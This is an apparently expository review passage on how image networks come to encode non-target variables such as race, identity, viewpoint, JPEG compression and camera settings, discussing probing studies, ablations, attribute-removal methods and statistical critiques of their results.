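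One control would change the reference orientations but keep the same images. The researchers could train one network with a common front for all the models in each category, and a second with a random reference orientation for each model, which would make identifying the model more useful for predicting rotation. If category or model identity were more decodable from the second network than from the first, the labels would be contributing to the effect, since the images were the same. Another control would avoid reference orientations by showing a network two views of the same object and training it to predict how far the object had turned between them.

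### Thirty scores from six seeds

Each combination of training set, target and layer produced 30 probe scores, from five folds and six random seeds. Xie and colleagues pooled these scores in their significance test. But the five scores from one seed come from the same network, and any two of the five probes share three quarters of their fitting images. If one network represents position unusually well, all five of its scores will be high.

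The effect on the test depends on how strongly the scores from a seed are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of the average of 30 scores is

(σ²/30) × (1 + 4ρ)

where σ² is the variance of a single score. A test that treats the scores as independent leaves out the second factor. At a correlation of 0.5, the true standard error is 1.7 times the one the test uses, and a difference that appears to be three standard errors is really about 1.7. At a correlation of 1, the 30 scores contain no more information than six.

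The reported effects may still be real, and six seeds can be enough to show them if the difference is consistent. The researchers could average the five folds for each seed, then compare the six full-variation averages with the six comparison averages. If variation had no effect, the chance that the full-variation averages would all be higher or all be lower than the comparison averages would be 2 in 924, or about 0.2%. Finding the same effect across pairs of variables would also be evidence that it is real, as long as the pairs did not share the same networks.

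Testing many layers separately makes isolated differences more likely to appear by chance. The exception in the last two layers is especially vulnerable to this problem because it is only part of one curve in one of the six pairs. The results from the two layers are also not fully independent, since the second layer computes its activations from the first. Finding the same difference in a new set of category-trained networks, with the last two layers chosen in advance as the place to test, would be much stronger evidence for invariance.

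### The same images with different labels

Xie and colleagues kept the target fixed and changed the images, whereas Mehta and Bonner trained networks on the same photographs with different labels. Mehta and Bonner cite Xie and colleagues among earlier work on training objectives but did not repeat the ablation. Their results still help us judge how far variation in the images can explain what a network learns.

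The researchers trained networks on about a million ImageNet photographs and reduced the usual 1,000 categories to as few as two. To make the labels, they found the directions along which another network's representations of the photographs varied most. Dividing the photographs at the median of the first direction gave two classes, adding the second direction gave four, and adding the third gave eight. An eight-class label gives at most three bits of information about a photograph. The networks were not trained to predict distinctions within each class, such as those between many kinds of animals, but these still varied across the images.

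Networks trained on eight classes matched macaque IT and the human ventral stream at least as well as networks trained on 1,000. The eight-class networks also separated broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles without training on those labels. Because the eight classes came from another network, they might have carried over some of its knowledge, so Mehta and Bonner made another eight by hand from three distinctions (natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor). A network trained on these matched the human ventral stream about as well as one trained on 1,000 categories. Detailed labels are evidently unnecessary for good brain alignment when the photographs are varied, which fits Xie and colleagues' finding that distance alone was enough.

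Varied images alone were not enough, however, because the labels also mattered. Mehta and Bonner made another set of labels by applying the same procedure to the raw pixels, which produced classes based on properties such as brightness and contrast. Networks trained on these classes saw the same photographs as the others but matched IT and the human ventral stream less well than an untrained network did. Brain alignment is only an indirect measure of whether the networks learned non-target variables. The researchers did not probe for these variables individually, and a network could represent several of them while matching the brain poorly.

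All of Xie and colleagues' targets require the network to find an object against a random background and analyze it, which may be why variation in category or position helps. Researchers could test this by training networks on the same images to predict something that does not depend on finding the object, such as the average brightness of the whole picture. If a brightness network trained on 117 categories represented category no better than one trained on a single category, variation would have helped the original networks only because their targets required them to analyze the object.

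## Faces: race and identity in networks trained to classify gender

Five years before Xie and colleagues' study, Song and Shmatikov removed the variation in a non-target variable from photographs of faces and found almost no effect (*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, 2019). They were concerned about privacy. Some systems run the first part of a network on a phone and send only its activations to a server, so the photograph never leaves the phone. This offers little protection if someone who receives the activations can infer a person's race or identity from them when the network only classifies gender. Song and Shmatikov called the learning of such variables "overlearning".

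### Decoding race, identity and scene type

They trained small convolutional networks to classify gender in two collections of faces, shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels. Each network had three convolutional layers, with 16, 32 and 64 filters, and then two fully connected layers of 128 and 64 units. For two other collections, they started from AlexNet's convolutional layers, which had already learned from ImageNet, and added new layers on top. They then probed the last fully connected layer for a non-target variable:

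| Images | Target, with the network's accuracy | Non-target variable | Guessing the commonest class | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 23,000 faces | Gender, 90.38% | Race | 42.52% | 62.18% |
| FaceScrub, 74,000 images of 500 people | Gender, 98.77% | Identity | 1.42% | 33.65% |
| Places365, 73,000 scenes | Indoor or outdoor, 91.41% | Scene type | 1.37% | 31.03% |
| PIPA, 60,000 photos of 2,000 people | Identity, 77.34% | Whether two heads came from the same photo | 68.50% | 87.95% |

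The scene result is hard to attribute to the indoor-or-outdoor task, because pretraining on ImageNet may already have made scene types easy to tell apart. The face classifiers had no comparable pretraining.

Song and Shmatikov wanted to rule out the possibility that the probes were simply exploiting a correlation with the target. They measured this with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when one of them determines the other:

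V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the two variables were independent, n is the number of images, and k is the number of classes in the variable with fewer classes. They reported values of 0.035 for gender and race, 0.044 for gender and identity, and 0.052 for indoor-or-outdoor and scene type.

The last two figures can't be right. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender label, and each scene type is either indoor or outdoor, so V should be 1 in both cases. The published values are almost exactly 1/√499 and 1/√364, which is what the formula gives for a perfect association if k is the number of people or scene types instead of 2. The error doesn't explain the probes' success, because a probe given only a person's gender could at best name the most common man or woman, which would be right less than 3% of the time. But with the corrected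 values, race is the only one of the three variables that is nearly independent of its target. If the same error affected the figure for race, the corrected value would still be below 0.1.

### Gender classifiers trained on faces of one race

Song and Shmatikov also chose race for their ablation. They trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then probed each one for race on test images of four races. The probes, unlike the classifiers, were trained on faces of every race.

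| Faces in the gender network's training images | Accuracy of the race probe |
|---|---|
| All races | 62.18% |
| White only | 61.95% |
| Black only | 61.99% |
| Asian only | 60.85% |
| Indian only | 60.81% |

The single-race networks kept between 93% and 99% of the full network's margin over guessing. If race had to vary in training for a network to represent it, the probe's accuracy should have fallen most of the way to the 42.52% expected from guessing. With about 4,600 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so even the largest drop, 1.4 points, could be noise. The single-race sets were also smaller than the full one, and less data usually produces poorer features, yet losing both data and variation in race lowered the probe's accuracy very little.

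This is strong evidence against the claim that a variable must vary in training before a probe can decode it. It is weaker evidence against the same claim about the properties that make up the variable, because people of one race still differ in skin tone, hair and the shape of their features, and lighting changes the apparent color of skin. A network trained on their faces may therefore develop filters for most of the properties that distinguish one race from another, which the probe can then combine. This may be why removing variation in category had the opposite effect in Xie and colleagues' rendered objects, because images of kettles contain few of the shapes that distinguish chairs from lamps. A stricter test with faces would use rendered heads with a single skin tone and a narrow range of shapes.

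The probe was a nonlinear neural network with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units. This affects how to interpret the 62.18% more than it affects the comparison between networks, because the probe was the same kind for every network.

### The missing untrained baseline

A more serious problem is that Song and Shmatikov compared the probes with guessing, not with probes on a network with random weights. Skin color is visible in the pixels, and a few layers of random filters might preserve enough of it for a probe to reach 60%. If so, the ablation compared five networks on something none of them had learned, which would explain why they scored the same.

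Another of their experiments gives some indirect evidence. They kept the convolutional layers of a gender network, attached new layers, and retrained the resulting network to predict race or identity from a small labeled set, 2% to 10% the size of the original. Compared with training a network from scratch on the same small set, starting from the gender network raised accuracy on identity by 7 to 15 points. Training on gender had therefore produced features that random starting weights lacked. For race, the gain was only 0.3 to 4.7 points.

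Song and Shmatikov also used CKA to compare each gender network's representations after training with those produced by its random starting weights. One network trained on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The 50-person network's representations changed less. Song and Shmatikov suggest that more complex data leads a network to develop more general features, which happen to be useful for other tasks. This is consistent with facilitation, but a larger change in representations doesn't show that identity became easier to decode. A network might also classify the gender of 50 people by memorizing their faces, which could require smaller changes to its weights.

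Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, ran the comparison that the face study lacked, though on a different kind of image. They trained a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer convolutional network, to detect 14 conditions in 76,205 chest X-rays, and trained another on the 59,238 that came from White patients. They froze each network and fitted a new final layer to predict race, which amounts to a linear probe. They did the same with a network trained on ImageNet and with random weights. The scores are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that the probe ranks a random patient from the group above a random patient from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing:

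| Source of the frozen weights | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Removing the variation in race made no clear difference, as with the faces. But a network with random weights achieved about 70% of the margin over guessing, and the ImageNet network, which had not been trained on X-rays, achieved the full margin. Race was therefore decodable from these networks mostly because information about it carried over from the images, and partly because training on images of any kind helps. The same explanation could well hold for the gender classifiers. A network trained on disease, sex and race together scored about 0.17 higher on race, so the images contained much more information about race than could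 be decoded from the other networks.

A similar ablation on mammograms also found that training on both races did not make race easier to recover from the network. Khara, Trivedi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction*, trained networks to sort breast density into four classes, using images from Black patients, White patients or both. A new final layer then distinguished Black from White patients with 74.2% accuracy on the Black-only network, 75.8% on the White-only network and 73.2% on the network trained on both. Always answering "Black" would have been right 58% of the time, and knowing the exact density class would have added less than half a percentage point. Invariance to race could explain the slightly lower score of the network trained on both, but that network also had about twice as many training images, so the cause is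 unclear. Khara and colleagues did not test a network with random weights.

### Demographic attributes in recent medical models

Many recent medical systems reuse one large pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, for many tasks. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted linear probes to three frozen encoders, using X-rays from 15,000 patients. The probes reached an AUC of 1.00 for sex and 0.78 for race on RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder, and 0.98 and 0.76 on DINOv2, a general-purpose one. Specialized training made little difference to these results, as with Glocker and colleagues' ImageNet network.

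How easily a probe can decode these attributes also depends on the tissue. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, analyzed 1.3 million microscope slides from 257,322 patients. They trained nonlinear networks on the frozen features of a pathology encoder to predict sex, age group and race. The average AUC was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race, but the AUC for sex ranged from 0.594 in the pancreas to 0.970 in the stomach. Chen and colleagues note that differences in disease, sampling and staining could account for some of this. The study shows that the features contain this information, but it doesn't show that the encoder's training put it there.

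Disease predictions do not necessarily depend on sex, even when it is easy to decode from an encoder. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, removed the linear component of each of 24 patient attributes from six encoders and retrained linear classifiers for ten findings. Sex was the easiest attribute to decode, with an AUC of 0.942, but removing it lowered the classifiers' average AUC by less than 0.001. Removing heart failure, which was harder to decode at 0.774, lowered the average by 0.018.

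Unequal error rates between groups don't reliably show that an encoder has learned about race either. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found that false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of 117 chest X-ray classifiers at one hospital. The differences also appeared when the encoder had random weights.

### Removing race and identity during training

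Song and Shmatikov tried to stop their networks from representing the non-target variables. One method was adversarial training, which Ravichander and colleagues also used to try to remove information about the letter c. The main network minimizes

γ log p(s | z) − log p(y | z)

where s is the attribute that a second network tries to predict from the activations z, y is the target, and γ sets how much weight removal gets relative to the task. They also tried a method that adds noise to the activations and penalizes the information they carry about the image and the attribute. Each cell gives the accuracy on the target, then the probe's accuracy on the attribute:

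| Non-target variable | No removal | Adversarial training | Information penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 90.38%, 62.18% | 90.15%, 53.28% | 88.15%, 53.30% |
| Identity | 98.77%, 33.65% | 97.90%, 30.23% | 97.66%, 10.61% |
| Scene type | 91.41%, 31.03% | 90.84%, 12.56% | 89.82%, 2.29% |
| Same photo | 77.34%, 87.95% | 52.02%, 69.96% | 29.64%, 82.02% |

They concluded that trying to remove an attribute either leaves it decodable or ruins the network's performance on its task. The PIPA results support this, but adversarial training nearly halved the race probe's margin over guessing while lowering gender accuracy by 0.23 points.

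But much of that reduction was superficial. Song and Shmatikov trained a separate network to predict race, learned a mapping from the censored activations to that network's activations, and probed the mapped activations. Accuracy on race rose from 53.28% to 59.38%. Accuracy on identity rose to 40.37%, higher than the ordinary probe had reached on the uncensored network, so that probe must have missed some of the information too. The information penalty was more effective against this method, with accuracy at 54.31% for race and 3.10% for scene type.

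Removing identity from earlier layers could reduce gender accuracy far more. With γ at 1, adversarial training on the first or third convolutional layer lowered it to about 53.5%, the same as guessing. Adversarial training on the fully connected layers lowered it by less than a percentage point, but the convolutional layers still made it easier to retrain the network to recognize people.

Song and Shmatikov suggest that some tasks may be impossible to learn without features that also reveal sensitive attributes. For identity and scene type, this follows from the labels alone. A person's identity determines their gender label, so activations with no information about identity would have none about gender. This argument does not apply to race, which is nearly independent of gender in UTKFace.

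Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, set out how large the unavoidable cost is. Suppose a disease affects a share π₀ of one group and π₁ of another, and the activations contain no information about group membership. The share of positive predictions, q, must then be the same in both groups. The error rate in each group is at least the gap between q and the true share, so

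e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

If 30% of one group and 10% of the other have the disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. For gender and race in UTKFace, this minimum is close to zero, so any substantial loss of accuracy would come from the removal method or features that both variables share.

Parikh and colleagues nearly removed sex from chest X-ray representations. In a network that detected edema (fluid in the lungs), the AUC for sex from the best of five probes fell from 0.98 to 0.62, while the AUC for edema fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. When Askari and Golnari used LEACE to remove sex, race and age from RAD-DINO, a linear probe's AUC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994.

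### Viewpoint and lighting in networks trained on identity

A face-recognition network can retain information about gender, lighting and viewing angle, even though recognizing a person in different light and from different angles seems to favor ignoring those differences. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, studied a 101-layer network trained to identify 58,020 people in 5.7 million everyday photographs. They tested it on images rendered from laser scans of 140 heads, at five angles from frontal to 60 degrees to the side and under two kinds of lighting. The network separated the 140 people almost perfectly. Linear readouts of its 512 top-layer activations also identified the lighting with 95.21% accuracy and the gender with 98.21%, where chance was 50% for both. The readouts estimated the viewing angle with an average error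 of 6.34 degrees, compared with 17 degrees for always guessing 30 degrees.

Images of the same person formed a cluster, which divided by lighting and then by viewpoint. The network could therefore recognize people without discarding information about lighting and viewpoint. *Challenging the Classical View* describes a network that was trained to label facial expressions and also learned to represent identity.

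Viewpoint, like position in DINOv3, can be decoded even when it explains little of the variance. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (2020), a linear regression on all the units predicted viewpoint to within 7.35 degrees for people not used to fit it. Viewpoint explained an average of only 0.2% of the variance in a unit's response, and at most 1.8%. But it had a small, statistically significant effect on more than half of the units, and the regression could combine those effects.

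## Cameras and image compression: when variation produces invariance

A photograph depends on the scene, the camera and the software that saved it. Most photographs reach a vision model as JPEG files. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, more coarsely at lower quality settings. It can also store color at half the resolution of brightness in each direction (a setting called 4:2:0) or at full resolution (4:4:4). At high quality the effects are hard to see. Compression is a convenient non-target variable to study because researchers can change it in any photograph without changing the scene.

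Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 frozen encoders represent such variables. Of these, 24 had learned to match images with captions, as CLIP does, 11 had trained on class labels, and 12 had learned from images alone. The researchers fitted linear probes for four properties of the processing and eight of the camera:

| Property | Number of classes | Chance |
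|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality and color resolution | 6 | 16.7% |
| Amount of sharpening | 3 | 33.3% |
| Amount of resizing | 3 | 33.3% |
| Interpolation method used in resizing | 4 | 25% |
| Camera maker | 9 | 11.1% |
| Camera model | 88 | 1.1% |
| Smartphone model | 12 | 8.3% |
| Smartphone or other camera | 2 | 50% |
| Exposure time | 16 | 6.3% |
| Aperture | 17 | 5.9% |
| ISO (sensitivity to light) | 16 | 6.3% |
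| Focal length | 13 | 7.7% |

### Recovering the processing and the camera

To test the processing properties, the researchers took photographs from ImageNet and iNaturalist, a collection of plants and animals. They gave each training image a randomly chosen setting, so a probe could not predict the compression from what the photograph showed. The researchers also tuned each probe separately, so that a fixed penalty would not favor one encoder over another.

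Probes on some caption-trained encoders identified the JPEG setting of ImageNet photographs with more than 80% accuracy, and sharpening and resizing were as easy to decode. The interpolation method was the hardest property to decode from every kind of encoder, but accuracy with the best encoders was still well above chance. A caption-trained ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, gave the best results for all four properties. ConvNeXts trained only on class labels also did well. Self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions, generally did worst.

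Camera properties are harder to study because a researcher can't change them after the photograph is taken. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their recorded camera settings. They took at most ten per photographer per month, and no photographer appeared in both the training and the test images. Even so, a probe might predict a setting from what the photograph shows. The team's blog post, also called *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, gives the example of night photographs. If photographers usually choose a high ISO at night, a probe for ISO may only be detecting darkness.

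The researchers therefore masked the center of each photograph, covering 90% of the image at first and 95% in a corrected version of the paper. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 95% mask leaves a frame less than three pixels wide. Masking 90% had already reduced the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes to nearly chance. The frame could still contain useful clues, however, since its brightness could help to separate night from day.

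The correction also changed the conclusion about self-supervised encoders. The blog post, which uses the earlier results, reports that they encode very little about the camera. The corrected paper claims only that they encode such properties to a lesser extent than caption-trained encoders. Probes also predicted aperture, ISO and shutter speed well above chance from all three kinds of encoder on ImageNet pictures rephotographed under controlled settings. Those settings covered a much wider range than the ones in the Flickr collection (ISO 200 to 12,800, compared with 50 to 3,200), so their effects were probably easier to see.

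Masking less of the image gave higher accuracy on the Flickr photographs, so a photograph's content seems to be related to the camera and its settings. This relationship complicates probing, but it might also explain why encoders represent cameras at all.

### When compression changes the predicted class

A variable can be decodable without affecting an encoder's judgment of which images are alike. To test for an effect, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor classifier, which assigns a test image to the class most common among the training images with the most similar activations. They then varied which training images shared the test image's compression:

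| Arrangement | Training images of the same class | Training images of other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same compression | Same compression |
| Helpful | Same compression | Different compression |
| Harmful | Different compression | Same compression |
| All different | Different compression | Different compression |

For many caption-trained encoders, accuracy was much higher in the helpful arrangement than in the harmful one, whereas it would be the same in all four cases if compression had no effect on the similarities. In one example, four of the ten nearest neighbors belonged to the right class at baseline, eight in the helpful arrangement and two in the harmful one. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while interpolation mostly had no significant effect. Self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

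The helpful and harmful arrangements are extreme, because each needs a separate training set for every test image. When the researchers assigned compression settings at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline. Compression lowers accuracy most when it is systematically related to class.

The researchers found a similar effect for cameras. They photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, from the same angle and in the same conditions. Given one photograph as a query, each encoder had to find the other photograph of the same scene among photographs of other scenes. An encoder's nearly perfect score could fall below 85% when the photographs of other scenes came from the same type of camera as the query. Both photographs in each pair showed the same thing, so their content could not explain the drop, although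 content might explain a probe's success on the Flickr collection.

### Linking compression to class

These encoders differed in architecture, training images and objectives, so comparing them could not identify the cause. A follow-up led by Stojnić, published in August 2026, directly tested one possible explanation, that encoders learn compression and camera traces because those traces help predict the labels or captions.

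The team trained ResNet-50 networks on copies of ImageNet that differed only in how compression settings were assigned to images. The 22 settings combined eleven quality levels from 75 to 95 with the two color resolutions. Each class was assigned one setting, which each of its images received with probability p. Otherwise, the image received a random setting. Compression therefore varied independently of class at p = 0 and was the same for every image of a class at p = 1.

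The design changes only how compression relates to the label and, unlike a variability ablation, keeps the amount of variation in compression roughly constant. As long as the classes are spread evenly over the settings, every compression setting remains about equally common at every value of p.

The researchers measured such relations with Cramér's V, the statistic that Song and Shmatikov used for gender and race. Here it has a simple value. If compression and class were independent, each setting would have a probability of 1/22 in every class. With the link, the class's own setting exceeds that by 21p/22, and each of the other 21 settings falls short of it by p/22. The χ² statistic divided by the number of images is therefore

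χ²/n = 22 × [(21p/22)² + 21 × (p/22)²] = 21p²

Dividing by 21, the number of settings minus one, and taking the square root gives V = p. So if half of the images follow the link, Cramér's V is 0.5.

When p was 0, a probe on the trained network decoded compression at about chance. This is the clearest case so far of a network becoming nearly invariant, in the sense of linear decodability, to a variable that changed throughout training. Decodability increased with p, and compression became easy to decode when it was related to the label, even though it varied just as much. Carry-over can't explain the difference, because the architecture was the same for every value of p.

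Compression could help the network classify images even though it is a weak predictor of class by itself. With 1,000 classes and 22 settings, about 45 classes share each setting even when p is 1, so a guess based only on an image's compression would be correct about 2% of the time. But compression would rule out more than 950 classes, leaving the network with a much easier choice among about 45.

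Two sizes of vision transformer showed the same pattern as ResNet-50, and the pattern also appeared when the researchers linked class to one of 13 amounts of resizing instead of to compression. Strengthening the link between compression and class also made other traces easier to decode, including resizing, even though those were not linked to class. This is likely because compression, resizing and sharpening all alter an image's fine detail, so filters that respond to one will often respond to the others. A network can therefore learn to represent a non-target variable that does not help with its task because that variable resembles one that does.

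In another version, the researchers linked compression perfectly to class for some classes and assigned it at random for the rest. This had a stronger effect than linking the same share of images within every class. One possible explanation is that it produces a higher Cramér's V. If a fraction f of the classes are linked, the calculation above gives χ²/n = 21f, so V = √f. Linking half of the classes therefore gives a V of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for linking half of the images in each class.

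### Detectors that learned to recognize JPEG files

Accidental links between compression and labels also occur outside controlled experiments. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. In GenImage, a large dataset for this task, the photographs are JPEG files from ImageNet and the generated images are uncompressed, so a network can tell them apart by detecting compression.

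To check whether a detector used this clue, Grommelt and colleagues tested one on face photographs that had never been compressed, then on the same photographs compressed by increasing amounts. It correctly classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real, rising to 94.8% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. The photographs were all real, so they had no signs of artificial generation for compression to destroy. The detector had learned to treat compression itself as a sign that an image was real.

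The researchers then removed the differences in compression and image size from the training data. This raised the detectors' average accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators by more than 11 percentage points. The original detectors had apparently relied on compression and size instead of features that would have transferred better.

Stojnić's team also reported in the follow-up that networks trained with a strong link between compression and class were better at detecting generated images, and attributed this to sensitivity to fine detail. But the team followed the procedure of a dataset that, according to Grommelt and colleagues, combines JPEG photographs with uncompressed generated images. Some of the advantage may therefore come from recognizing compression.

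### Where in the network the trace disappears

Stojnić's team also probed each of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, compression and resizing were already easy to decode after the second block and easier after the third, but became harder to decode in the deeper blocks. In a network trained with a strong link between compression and class, decoding kept getting easier through the last block.

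The early layers are thus similar in this respect whether or not compression helps with classification. This is plausible because filters that detect edges and fine textures will also respond to the boundaries between JPEG blocks. The later layers reduce the information about compression under ordinary training, but make it more accessible when compression is strongly linked to the class.

In Xie and colleagues' category networks, the effect of variation in position changed with depth in a similar way. However, the rise for compression in the early blocks may be due more to the architecture and general training than to variation.

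In the strongly linked network, the decoding score for resizing kept rising through the deeper blocks, as it did for compression, even though resizing had no controlled link to class. It would be useful to repeat the measurement on the network trained with p = 0, where compression scored near chance at the end. If compression were decodable in that network's early blocks, the final score would reflect later layers removing the trace. If not, independent variation would have changed the early filters themselves.

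### Measuring distraction

The follow-up used a distraction score, based on the nearest-neighbor test, to measure how much a trace interferes with recognizing the class. The more accuracy drops when compression and class favor different neighbors, the higher the score. A score of zero means no interference. For cameras, the score is calculated from the paired photographs.

The score can be low even when a probe decodes the trace well. A trace, like position in representation A, may contribute little to the variance of the activations, and then it has little effect on which images are nearest to each other.

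The distraction score increased as the researchers strengthened the link between compression and class. A visualization of two ImageNet classes shows how large this effect can be. In the network trained on the original images, activations for the two classes were reasonably well separated, and images with different compression overlapped. In the network trained with p = 1, the classes were almost completely mixed, and the activations separated by compression. Because the visualization covers only two classes, it illustrates the distraction scores but adds little independent evidence.

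### Photographs with captions

ImageNet has a fixed set of classes, but caption-trained encoders learn from free text. To test whether links between content and camera matter for them too, Stojnić's team used photographs from Re-LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They clustered a million captions into 6,238 topics and assigned each remaining caption to the closest topic. They then selected three training sets, one with the ordinary relation between topic and camera properties, one with a stronger relation and one with a weaker relation.

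Encoders trained on the set with the stronger relation had worse distraction scores and recognized image content less accurately. The weaker relation had the opposite effect. Results for vision transformers and ConvNeXts were consistent with those for ResNet-50.

However, the strength of the relation between camera and content had no clear effect on how well probes could decode camera properties. So the experiment supports the claim that this relation makes cameras more distracting, but gives little support to the claim that it makes their properties easier to decode.

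This experiment is also less controlled than the one on ImageNet. A researcher can recompress a photograph but can't retake it with another camera, so the three sets had to contain different photographs. The same topics were common in all three, which removes one obvious difference. But choosing photographs so that each topic's come from only a few cameras might also mean they come from fewer photographers, places or years. That reduced variety could lower the encoder's accuracy even if the encoder ignored the camera.

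### Augmentation as independent variation

Data augmentation randomly alters images during training, which adds variation that is independent of the label. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) describes it as a substitute for intervening in the process that generated the data. In one of the paper's examples, the color of a handwritten digit is related to its label. Recoloring the digits at random produces images like those that would have resulted if someone had chosen each digit's color without regard to its label.

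The same reasoning applies to compression. Suppose the training software recompresses a random share q of the images, using random settings, and the new compression hides the old. The link between compression and class then falls from p to p(1 − q). If q is 0.5, a link of 0.8 becomes 0.4. Compression varies no less than before, but it is less useful for predicting the class.

Ramos and colleagues suspected that augmentation explained why self-supervised encoders were less sensitive than caption-trained ones. Many self-supervised methods train a network to produce similar activations for two heavily altered copies of an image, while caption-trained encoders are usually trained on images with few alterations. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a CLIP-style vision transformer with and without random color changes, grayscale conversion and blurring. With these augmentations, processing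 properties became much harder to decode and affected recognition much less. Camera properties also became harder to decode, but less consistently. The results were similar whether the researchers trained the encoder from scratch or started from one already trained on two billion images.

Augmentation explains only part of the difference. SigLIP, another family of caption-trained encoders, encodes JPEG compression less strongly than many others even though its training does not use heavy augmentation. Self-supervised encoders are also not fully invariant. Stojnić's team suggests that two copies of the same image share traces of its compression and camera, which can help the network match them. On this account, the traces also correlate with the correct answer in self-supervised training, and augmentation weakens that correlation.

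For networks trained on ImageNet labels, the follow-up compared augmentation with a linear layer added after training. The researchers trained this layer to make compression unpredictable from its output while keeping the output close to the original activations. They also combined the two methods:

| Measure | Original ResNet-50 | Augmentation | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG probe accuracy (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
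| Resizing probe accuracy (chance 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Camera-maker probe accuracy (chance 11.1%) | 23.8% | 21.4% | 19.4% | 18.9% |
| Distraction by JPEG | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Accuracy at recognizing content | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

The combination removed nearly all the distraction caused by JPEG compression, yet a probe could still decode the compression eight points above chance. It also lowered accuracy at recognizing content by 1.7 points. The added layer was trained against compression alone, but it also made resizing and the camera's maker harder to decode, which fits the finding that networks represent these traces in overlapping ways.

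The augmentations that worked did not test independent variation alone. Blurring also removes fine detail, including much of the evidence of compression. A network trained on blurred images may therefore represent compression poorly both because its training images contained less of that evidence and because blurring made compression a less reliable clue. Randomly recompressing the images would be a cleaner test, and the p = 0 condition comes close to that.

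Augmentation also raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings, from 26.4% to 30.0%, and on another set of artistic renditions from 34.5% to 37.7%. The cause is again unclear. Less reliance on compression could have contributed, but drawings lack the colors and fine textures of photographs, so random color changes, grayscale conversion and blurring would help even if compression played no part.

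Earlier work had reached a similar conclusion about visible properties. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. Their measure of invariance was

invariance = (b − d) / b

where d is the distance between the activations for an image and for an altered copy, and b is the typical distance between the activations for two different images. If the altered copy is 0.1 away and different images are 0.5 apart, invariance is 0.8.

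Training on ImageNet increased invariance to shifts in position and to changes in appearance such as brightness. It had no effect on average invariance to enlargement, and it reduced invariance to rotation. Bouchacourt and colleagues then estimated which alterations best accounted for the differences between ImageNet photographs of the same class. Training tended to increase invariance to those alterations and decrease it to others. Standard augmentation increased invariance to position only a little, so they concluded that most of the invariance came from variation already in the photographs.

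This agrees with the p = 0 result, because the label does not depend on differences within a class. But the evidence is less direct, because Bouchacourt and colleagues compared different alterations in the same networks and did not train networks on photographs with one kind of variation removed. Their measure is also based on distances between activations, so it is closer to the distraction score than to a probe.

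### Generated images with one compression setting

Changing the link between compression and class does not show what happens when compression doesn't vary at all, but one of the follow-up's experiments comes close to testing this. The team took images of the ImageNet classes generated by Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, saved them all with the same high-quality JPEG setting, and trained a network on them.

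This resembles a variability ablation. The training images did not differ in compression after generation, so the network could not learn from such differences. A probe should have done badly if the network needed them to represent compression, but it identified the JPEG setting of test images with 29.9% accuracy and the amount of resizing with 61.6%. The team describes these figures as comparable to those for the original ImageNet. Compared with the 37.3% and 63.4% in the table above, the probe kept about two thirds of the margin over chance for compression and almost all of it for resizing. The distraction scores were 2.0 for compression and 6.1 for resizing.

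Taken at face value, the results would fit the idea that variation produces invariance. The network trained on one compression setting still encoded compression, while the network trained with 22 settings applied at random barely did. Training on a single setting does not push a network to ignore differences in compression, and its filters for edges and textures may respond to them anyway. Song and Shmatikov's gender networks similarly still encoded race after training on faces of one race.

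Saving every image with the same setting may not have made compression constant. Stable Diffusion learned from compressed photographs and may have learned to reproduce the traces of compression. If it gave images of birds different traces from images of kitchens, the link between compression and class would have remained in the pixels. Stojnić's team favors this explanation.

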